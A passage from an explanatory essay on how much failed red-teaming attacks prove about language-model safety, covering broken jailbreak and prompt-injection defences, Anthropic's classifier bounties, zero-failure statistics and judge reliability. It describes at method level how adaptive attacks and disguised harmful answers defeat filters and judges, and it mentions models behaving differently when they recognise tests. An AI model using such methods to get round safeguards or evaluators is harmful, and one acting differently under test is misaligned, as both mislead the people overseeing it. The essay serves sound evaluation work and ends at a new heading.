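In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research works out the consequences for computer security in general. He defines a set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A bad outcome shows that a system is not in the set, but the absence of one does not show that the system is in it, because a bad outcome could still happen. Herley reports that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. Those years neither show that the password is safe nor refute a prediction that an attacker will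 eventually guess it.

Herley argues that nobody can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary, such as "you are not secure unless you change your password regularly". To do so, someone would have to find a person who never changes the password and is nevertheless secure, and nobody can observe that a person is secure. A report that a defence held supports a different kind of claim, that a measure is sufficient. Other people can refute that claim with one successful attack, although no number of failed attacks can prove it.

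Herley worries mainly that unnecessary security measures accumulate, because a new threat can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify dropping one. Reports of resistance can contribute to this. If a company adds a filter and testers then find no jailbreak, readers may credit the filter even if the model would have refused without it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) suggests that tests of a model's safeguards should perhaps always include a version without them for comparison.

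The premise about coverage rests on the difference between average and worst-case behaviour. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate how a system performs on average. To measure its worst case, testers would need the best possible attack, which they can only approximate. Random testing is especially poor at finding rare failures. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Real attackers do not choose inputs at random, and one who understands the defence may find the fault much sooner.

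Carlini and colleagues see very little value in tests that only reuse existing attacks. Researchers tuned those attacks to earlier defences, so they may fail against a new one because they don't suit it. Testers have to work out why the known attacks fail and then design attacks for the new defence.

Developers who test their own defences have just spent months making them work and must now try as hard as they can to break them. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that you are the easiest person to fool. The two-week team from the opening example wanted to find a universal jailbreak, so its failure is stronger evidence than a developer's, but it probably knows less about how the filters work.

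Sceptics can easily take these premises too far. Carlini and colleagues write that a powerful adversary's failure to make a system misbehave is strong evidence that chance events will not make it misbehave either. They also hold that people can have confidence in a defence only after adaptive attackers have tried and failed to break it. The value of a negative result therefore depends mostly on how good the attack was, which readers cannot judge from the success rate alone.

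The remaining premise is that readers often treat a red-teaming result as a guarantee. CSET makes this observation, and writes that red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, only indicates how a model might fail. A company that promises to red-team a model "for safety" is promising to measure its safety, but the audience often hears that the model will be safe afterwards. CSET recommends reading the results as a snapshot of what happened under specific conditions. Its analysis draws on a December 2024 workshop with participants from universities, government and industry. It does not include a survey of how customers or officials interpret such reports, so this premise has less evidence than the others. Testers can also do more to change this premise than the others, by stating plainly what they tried.

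### Defences that researchers published and later broke

Sceptics can also point to a long record of failed defences. It begins with defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, such as a picture altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers had quickly found the evaluations of most proposed defences to be incorrect or incomplete, and cited 17 papers in support. In one of those papers, from 2017, Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

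In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a common way that evaluations of defences go wrong. Standard attacks used a model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. Some defences distorted the gradients, so these attacks failed. But the damaging inputs still existed, and attackers who understood the defence could find them another way. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues returned to attacks designed for specific image defences, known as adaptive attacks.

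The same problem recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

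The defences used four approaches: adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking the model with information hidden from the attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that contains hostile instructions. Developers can add seven of the eight to an existing model, and the table shows how often two attacks succeeded against those seven on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The first is the benchmark's own fixed attack, and the second is an automated search that adapted to the system.

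| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
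| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer could have added any of the seven defences to that model, run the fixed attack and truthfully reported a success rate of zero. The defence would have appeared to provide resistance that the model already had, and an adaptive attacker would still have succeeded about half the time or more.

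The other five results were similar. The eighth defence on AgentDojo, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. They reached 100% against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO, which are both jailbreak defences. They succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ. They also got past Data Sentinel in every case, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no injections.

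More than 500 human testers entered the study's online competition, which had $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people could try a scenario and one success was enough, whereas the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

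Most individual submissions failed, even against systems that somebody eventually broke. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, depending on the model's settings. A small team that made a hundred attempts could easily have found no successful attack.

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they attacked, but this doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. They chose which defences to attack, picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each, and assumed an attacker with ample computing power. They left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because in most of their scenarios an injection against such a system was certain to fail. These systems suit only some tasks, and Nasr and colleagues say they make agents noticeably less useful. Still, an outsider can read the design of such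 a system and check why it resists this kind of attack, which a run of failed attacks doesn't allow.

Some of the broken defences may also help a little. With Spotlighting or PIGuard, the adaptive search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini about half the time, compared with 75% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures and note that results vary considerably from run to run. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

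### The Constitutional Classifiers case

Anthropic has published both failed and successful attacks on successive versions of one defence, called Constitutional Classifiers, so readers can compare each announcement with what happened later. The classifiers are filters that check what users send to Claude, the company's chat model, and what Claude sends back. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

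The first large test was a two-month bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people and about 183 actively participated. Participants had to find one method that would make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, and an automated judge compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have said. No method in the 113 reports submitted produced answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail.

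Sharma and colleagues report more than 3,000 hours of effort. Their best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, and acknowledge that this may make it too high.

The null finding also depends on the definition of success. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the unguarded model's detail. If Anthropic had counted answering most of the questions at that level of detail as success, it would have announced at least nine successful attacks. When the judge required full detail, no report contained adequate answers to more than five questions.

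One other report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in Anthropic's deployment of the filter. The fault let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. They did not count the report because the filter had detected the harmful content. Leaving it out is reasonable for a claim about the filter, but an attacker would have cared only about getting the text.

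The system in the bounty was also impractical, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built improved filters for chemical-weapons questions, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model with these filters refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the bounty participants never attacked this version.

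Anthropic's announcement of 3 February 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*, mostly distinguishes the system that people attacked from the practical version, which was tested automatically. But one passage says the company had improved the system "to achieve a similar level of robustness" without repeating that the evidence came from automated tests. A hurried reader could conclude that the practical version had survived 3,000 hours of human attack.

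On the same day, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline, and it paid the four $55,000 in total. Anthropic noted that the demonstration was easier to attack than a real service, because participants got feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough and the company did not update the filters during the week.

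This outcome refuted the broader inference that filters of this kind prevent universal jailbreaks, but it did not contradict Anthropic's literal claims. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the bounty, and the announcement warned that the filters might not stop every one. The amount of effort was also an unreliable guide to whether the filters would hold, as about 3,700 hours produced a universal jailbreak in this test and a probably similar number produced none in the bounty. The two tests differed in their questions, participants and feedback.

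Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another bounty on an updated version that the company had not yet deployed publicly. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor and reported new attacks on the previous generation. In about 695,000 queries, testers found 13 serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions with half the detail the unguarded model gave. Four of the attacks worked on all eight questions and, by the testers' own account, took an average of 27 hours to find. The null finding from 2025 therefore did not hold for a later system of the same general design.

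Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the separate input and output filters with a single filter that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers sent 226,000 queries and found two serious weaknesses. One worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

A version that used less compute had a small filter screen all traffic and a larger one examine what the small filter flagged. Testers in the bounty found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, but no single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate, but anyone who read only the main text would have wrongly concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

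For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of human attacks. No attack obtained answers to all eight questions with detail comparable to an undefended model's, and the filters flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The abstract calls this strong protection against universal jailbreaks. Readers have reason to be cautious about that claim, because the bounty had missed the universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version.

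In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies said the team had found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and had jailbroken every model it had tested. He also described progress, as the team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. He calls time a rough measure, but a customer can use it to estimate how much work an attacker with similar skills would need, which they can't do if they only know that a model is "not yet broken".

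### How publication helped researchers find the failures

Broken defences also provide an argument for publishing. Nasr and colleagues were able to show that the defences failed partly because the developers had published what they built and how well they thought it worked. In some experiments, the automated attacker received the methods section of the defence's paper. Against MELON, the attacker succeeded 76% of the time on one model without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and its implementation. If the developers had not published, companies might still have used the defences, and outsiders would have been less likely to discover the problem.

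Attackers can sometimes test a defence that has not been published. Nasr and colleagues broke Model Armor, a proprietary Google product, by using feedback from the filter. But attackers need at least access to a working system, and readers need a definite claim to compare with the attackers' results.

Herley's distinction supports this reply, because a claim that a defence is sufficient can be corrected for as long as people can attack it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) goes further and proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples. It draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who held that scientific theories and even mathematical theorems improve through attempts to refute them.

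A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If the two-week team wrote only that the assistant "is robust", critics could defeat the claim by imagining an attacker with access to the company's servers, and defenders could dismiss any real jailbreak as unrealistic. The team could instead claim that nobody with an ordinary account and two weeks would get complete instructions for a named task from a given version of the assistant. Another team could refute that claim by getting the instructions under those conditions. An attack through the company's servers would reveal a different weakness but would not refute it.

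Carlini and colleagues also say the threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. Under it, a defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it. Anthropic partly followed the principle in its first bounty. It described the system's architecture to participants, but Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for security reasons.

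Reports that a defence failed also need checking. In the tests of StruQ, the automated attacker learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited a known tendency of language models and showed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

Sceptics can answer that correction is slow and nobody has a duty to attempt it, so readers may rely on a mistaken report in the meantime. A defence researcher can release the defence for others to test, but the two-week team cannot release another company's model, and the version it tested may disappear before anyone repeats the attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers release their code and give people an easy way to attack the defence by hand. Anthropic's demonstration offered something similar for a closed system by inviting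 strangers to attack it, paying those who succeeded and adding their results to the original announcement page.

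## How much a failed attack proves

No number of failed attacks can prove a system secure, but a run of failures puts an upper bound on how often attacks of the same kind are likely to succeed. The bound depends on the number of attempts and on several assumptions, some of which rarely hold in tests of AI models.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose that every attempt on the chat assistant has the same chance *p* of success, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* attempts all fail with probability

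(1 − *p*)^*n*

If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, a test of 100 attempts finds nothing 90% of the time. With the two-week team's 3,400 valid attempts, the chance of finding nothing falls to 3.3%. The team therefore has good reason to doubt that the success rate is as high as one in 1,000, but little reason to doubt a rate of one in 10,000, because 71% of tests this size would find nothing at that rate.

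To get a limit from this formula, statisticians usually look for the success rate at which a test would come out clean only 5% of the time. They set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When every attempt fails, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. For 3,400 attempts, the bound is 0.088%, or about one in 1,130. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one success. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the team believed before the test.

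The rule is well established in medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. Later medical writers recommended reporting upper bounds on the risk of complications that had not yet occurred.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.57%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that commonly used jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that some researchers use as few as 40. With 40 prompts, a result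 of no harmful answers is compatible with a success rate of up to 7%.

False certification occurs when a test finds no failures even though the true failure rate is unacceptably high. Suppose a rate of 0.1% is too high. A model that fails at that rate will pass a 520-prompt test with no failures 59.4% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes at least 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough. The table gives the chance of a clean result for several failure rates and test sizes. The column for 3,400 applies Kaur's formula to the two-week team.

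| True failure rate | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 3,400 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 71.2% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A low success rate per attempt, *p*, can still mean a high risk, because attackers can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If the true rate were 0.088%, the team's upper bound, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding.

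*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows that a harmful request that fails once can succeed when repeated. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, answered 50 harmful requests once each, and a judge that was itself a language model found no successes. The researchers then sent each request 100 times without changing the wording, and the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal review by hand put the share at about 42%. The judge's two results are compatible because, if every answer had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, about half of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 tries, but a test of 50 single answers would find no successes about 70% of the time.

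### When a clean test outweighs a failure

An upper bound shows which rates a result makes implausible, while the likelihood ratio measures how far the result should change anyone's mind. The ratio is the probability of the result if the system is risky, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information, and a ratio of 0.1 shifts the odds tenfold towards "acceptable".

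Kaur compares a risky system with one that fails half as often. With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the risky system passes a 520-prompt test without a failure 59.4% of the time and the safer one 77.1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 59.4 / 77.1, or 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still put the chance that the system is the risky one at 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person would put the chance at 7%.

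The next table shows Kaur's results as likelihood ratios, along with the ratios for exactly one failure in 520 prompts. Ratios below 1 are evidence for the safer system, and ratios above 1 for the risky one.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

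The risky system is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt, so a single failure doubles the odds that the tested system is the risky one. The tested system also passed the other 519 prompts, which lowers those odds. When failures are rare, both systems would pass nearly all of those prompts, so the passes lower the odds only slightly and the odds still nearly double overall.

Passing all *n* prompts multiplies the odds by roughly e^(−*np*/2), where *p* is the risky system's failure rate, and failing exactly one multiplies them by about 2 × e^(−*np*/2). These shifts are equally strong in opposite directions when their product is 1, which happens at *p* = 0.693/*n*. That rate is about 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.02% for 3,400. At higher rates the clean test is stronger evidence than the single failure, and at lower rates it is weaker.

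Kaur uses this result to argue against critics who call safety benchmarks close to worthless. The argument is sound for common failures, but one comparison in it is easy to misread. Kaur writes that at a 1% failure rate, a clean test of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. As the table shows, a single failure at that rate is also evidence that the system is the safer one, because the risky one would fail about five times on average. A clean test outweighs a failure that is evidence for the risky one only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

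These ratios also concern how often a system fails. Kaur accepts that one reproducible failure is strong evidence that a model can produce a forbidden answer, and that a clean test is almost no evidence that it can't. The sceptics' argument therefore still holds where a single complete answer, such as instructions for a weapon, could be enough to cause harm. But a clean test can be very valuable evidence about milder harms that matter mainly when they are frequent.

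How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur calculates that the regulator should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. A test with no failures reaches that ratio after 915 prompts if the risky failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With at most 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures cannot even halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the risky rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence for such rare failures. The true failure rates for catastrophic misuse are largely unmeasured, so it is unclear which categories of misuse this conclusion applies to.

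### Why one campaign can outweigh thousands of prompts

The likelihood ratio also applies to a skilled team that adapts its attacks. Suppose the team's campaign fails 10% of the time against weak systems and 90% of the time against acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 10 / 90, or 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence between attack success rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. It needs so many because nearly all of its prompts would fail against either system, while the campaign usually breaks a weak system and fails against an acceptable one.

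The attack success rate does not measure how well a campaign distinguishes weak systems from acceptable ones. Another campaign might also break weak systems 90% of the time but break acceptable ones 85% of the time, perhaps because its judge counts harmless answers as successes. One failure of that campaign has a ratio of 0.67. Five failures in a row have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is still slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the discriminating campaign. If a campaign broke both kinds of system equally often, its failure would provide no evidence about which kind it had attacked.

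Kaur chose these campaign rates to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from real campaigns. The comparison also depends on how rare the failure is. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100,000 clean prompts would be far stronger evidence than the discriminating campaign, but at 0.001% they would give a ratio of 0.61. The campaign would then be the stronger evidence if it could still find such a rare weakness nine times out of ten.

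Testers can easily overcount their trials. If an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Suppose 2,500 of the two-week team's 3,400 valid attempts were known attacks that it prepared in advance, and the other 900 belonged to its adaptive search. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.12% on the success rate of the known attacks. The adaptive search counts as a single failed campaign, and with *n* = 1 the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so that failure alone gives almost no information about how often similar campaigns would succeed.

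A failed campaign is more informative if it includes a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure against a system with a known weakness and record how often they find it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the results. A control can also reveal faulty tools, whose effects a team could otherwise mistake for resistance. Beyer and colleagues found that the success rate of one standard attack on the same model varied between 71% and 85% with reasonable differences in setup, and that an error in handling spaces could cut an attack's success rate by 28%.

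FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough positive control. It tested four models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones, and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of serious misuse. Sixty-three of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert-guided ones were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

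The zeros for Claude and GPT are more convincing because the same toolkit worked on Grok and Gemini. The zero from the 500 expert-guided jailbreaks is stronger evidence than the zero from the 1,000 random ones, because the expert-guided set worked far more often where there was a weakness to find. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. They use the zeros to estimate a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak with their method, and state that passing their test does not guarantee security.

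### Hours without a break

Testers often measure human effort in hours. If breaks occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting that to 5% gives an upper bound of λ ≈ 3/*T*, the rule of three again. For 3,000 hours, roughly the effort Anthropic announced for its first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, the bound is one break per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were that high, another 1,000 hours would have a 63% chance of producing at least one break.

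This calculation assumes a constant rate, so an attacker's first hour is as likely to produce a break as the fortieth. In practice, attackers build on what they have learned. If 150 people each spend 20 hours on a system and the easiest attack takes one person 30 hours of continuous work, they will find nothing in 3,000 hours, but one person who spends a week on it may succeed. The rate can also jump when somebody publishes a new method, and testing with older methods provides little evidence of how well the system resists the new one.

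In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much it matters whether an attacker keeps its progress after a failure. In their example, an AI agent must complete four steps of a dangerous task. Evaluators test each step ten times from a prepared starting point, and all 40 runs fail. The evaluators want to state with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures support that statement for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, they support it for only 10. The model describes AI agents, but human attackers also keep much of what they learn from a failure, so the second case is probably the closer comparison.

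The hourly bound also holds only if attackers are alike. In Timm and colleagues' tests, an expert-guided jailbreak was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. If beginners contributed 2,900 of the 3,000 hours and experts the other 100, the upper bound for experts is 0.03 breaks an hour, or one every 33 hours. Readers can make this calculation only if a report lists hours separately by skill and method.

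### Attempts that are not independent

The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* assumes that attempts are independent, but testers often write many prompts from the same template, and if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The two-week team's 2,500 known attacks would then count as about 735 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.12% to 0.41%. Kaur calls this adjustment a first approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

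A developer who fixes each break and restarts the count from zero gets another chance at a lucky clean run every time. For this kind of testing, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method that bounds the chance that the next output will contain a type of failure the developer has not yet seen. The bound remains valid whenever the developer decides to stop. They tried the method on records of real coding sessions. It works best when the test tasks resemble ordinary use or differ from it in a known way, so it is less suited to attacks, because the developer does not know how attackers choose their inputs.

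The same difficulty affects every bound in this section, because *p* is the success rate of attempts chosen the way the testers chose theirs. Kaur notes that a clean result on one population of prompts sets no limit on failures in another unless something links the two. An adaptive attacker moves towards inputs that look promising, and so may succeed far more often. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

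A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more often and received better safety scores. In other experiments, altering models' internal signals for being tested changed how readily they complied with harmful requests. If the assistant treated all 3,400 attempts as a test and refused for that reason, the refusals would reflect one decision, and more prompts would add little evidence. This bias may be smaller for jailbreaks than for other safety tests, because a real attacker's messages may look as suspicious as a tester's.

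### When the judge misses a success

Different scoring methods can give opposite results for the same attack. In October 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reported on attacks that translated requests into low-resource languages, which have little training data. The researchers tried 50 requests on each of three small models, for 150 cases in total. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave an attack success rate of 96.0%. A language-model judge, which also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, gave 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 answers from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

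Judges can also miss successes. For an attack that uses fictional scenarios, a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers found no successes in 150 cases, while the language-model judge found 56. A team that used only the classifier would have reported that the attack failed. The researchers had not checked their language-model judge against independent human labels, so the study does not establish which verdicts are correct.

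A test that reports zero successes has no false alarms, but its judge may have missed real successes. If the judge catches a share *s* of true successes and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *sp*)^*n*, and the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*sn*). *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. Three language-model judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, and a classifier built for the task caught 97.4%. The two-week team's bound of 0.41% would rise to about 0.6% with the best of the three language-model judges and to almost 7% with the worst.

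Gao also put harmless framing around harmful answers without changing the harmful text. This reversed the language-model judges' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. A model that opens with a refusal and then provides the harmful information might therefore receive a perfect safety score.

Other studies support this caution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels to show that automated judges perform little better than chance on answers to attacks. Its researchers labelled only answers that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, so the study measures false alarms better than missed successes. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused a harmless request (a correlation of 0.990), but poorly on borderline answers to harmful ones (0.356).

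If a person spot-checks 300 of the two-week team's recorded refusals and finds no hidden successes, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the refusals could still be successes. That is well above the 0.41% the team wants to claim. The team would learn more by giving the judge several hundred answers known to be harmful and counting how many it catches. Those answers should come from the same kinds of attack the team used, because a judge that catches undisguised harmful answers may miss disguised ones.

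Some attempts have no usable verdict. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found that testing software often records these as failed attacks. They argue that this hides some of the most serious successes, because blocked, cut-off and half-compliant answers are especially likely when an attack is working. They base this argument on experience with such tools and a formula, not on measured rates. It is still a good reason for the team to report its 600 timeouts separately, since some may have been successes.

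### Comparing two success rates

A buyer may want to know whether a clean result means one assistant is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

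Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a published comparison of two attacks, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% attack was given 392 answers to each request and counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. The other attack was given one answer per request. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The comparison therefore does not show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that makes answers more varied, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

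Flawed prompts or a flawed judge can make measurements wrong. One study counted requests for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful, so a model that answered them wrongly looked unsafe. A judge may also make different mistakes on different models. In a worked example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

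Testers who try 500 requests once each without success have weaker evidence of resistance than testers who try each request 100 times without success, although both might report "0%". Two 0% results support the claim that two systems are similarly resistant only if the testers used the same goals, number of tries and definition of success, and the judge missed about the same share of successes on each system. Even then, the true success rates could differ, because each could be anywhere below its upper confidence bound.

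### What a tester may write

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is a good model for how to word a clean result. An automated evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 test components, which put the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 13.9%. The researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, so they reported that the evaluator met it under the conditions they tested. They explicitly did not claim that the evaluator never raises false alarms or that the limit would hold for other kinds of component.

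The two-week team could follow this example for its 2,500 known attacks. It would allow for similar prompts and for a judge that catches about 65% of successes, and state what kind of attempt the bound covers. The strongest sentence it could write would be fairly weak:

> "We made 2,500 valid attempts on this version with known attacks and recorded no successes. Allowing for similarity among the prompts and for successes we may have missed, we estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of such attempts would succeed."

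To write a stronger sentence, the team would need more campaigns and a positive control. Suppose three teams attack the assistant separately and all fail, while the same procedure succeeds in 18 of 20 campaigns against an earlier version with a known weakness. The 18 successes suggest a success rate of 90%, but a rate as low as 72% is also plausible. At 72%, all three campaigns would fail about 2% of the time. The teams could then write:

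> "Three separate two-week campaigns failed to obtain complete instructions from this version. The same procedure succeeded in 18 of 20 campaigns against the earlier version. If this version were as easy to break, we estimate that all three campaigns would have failed no more than about 2% of the time."

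## How selective publication distorts the record

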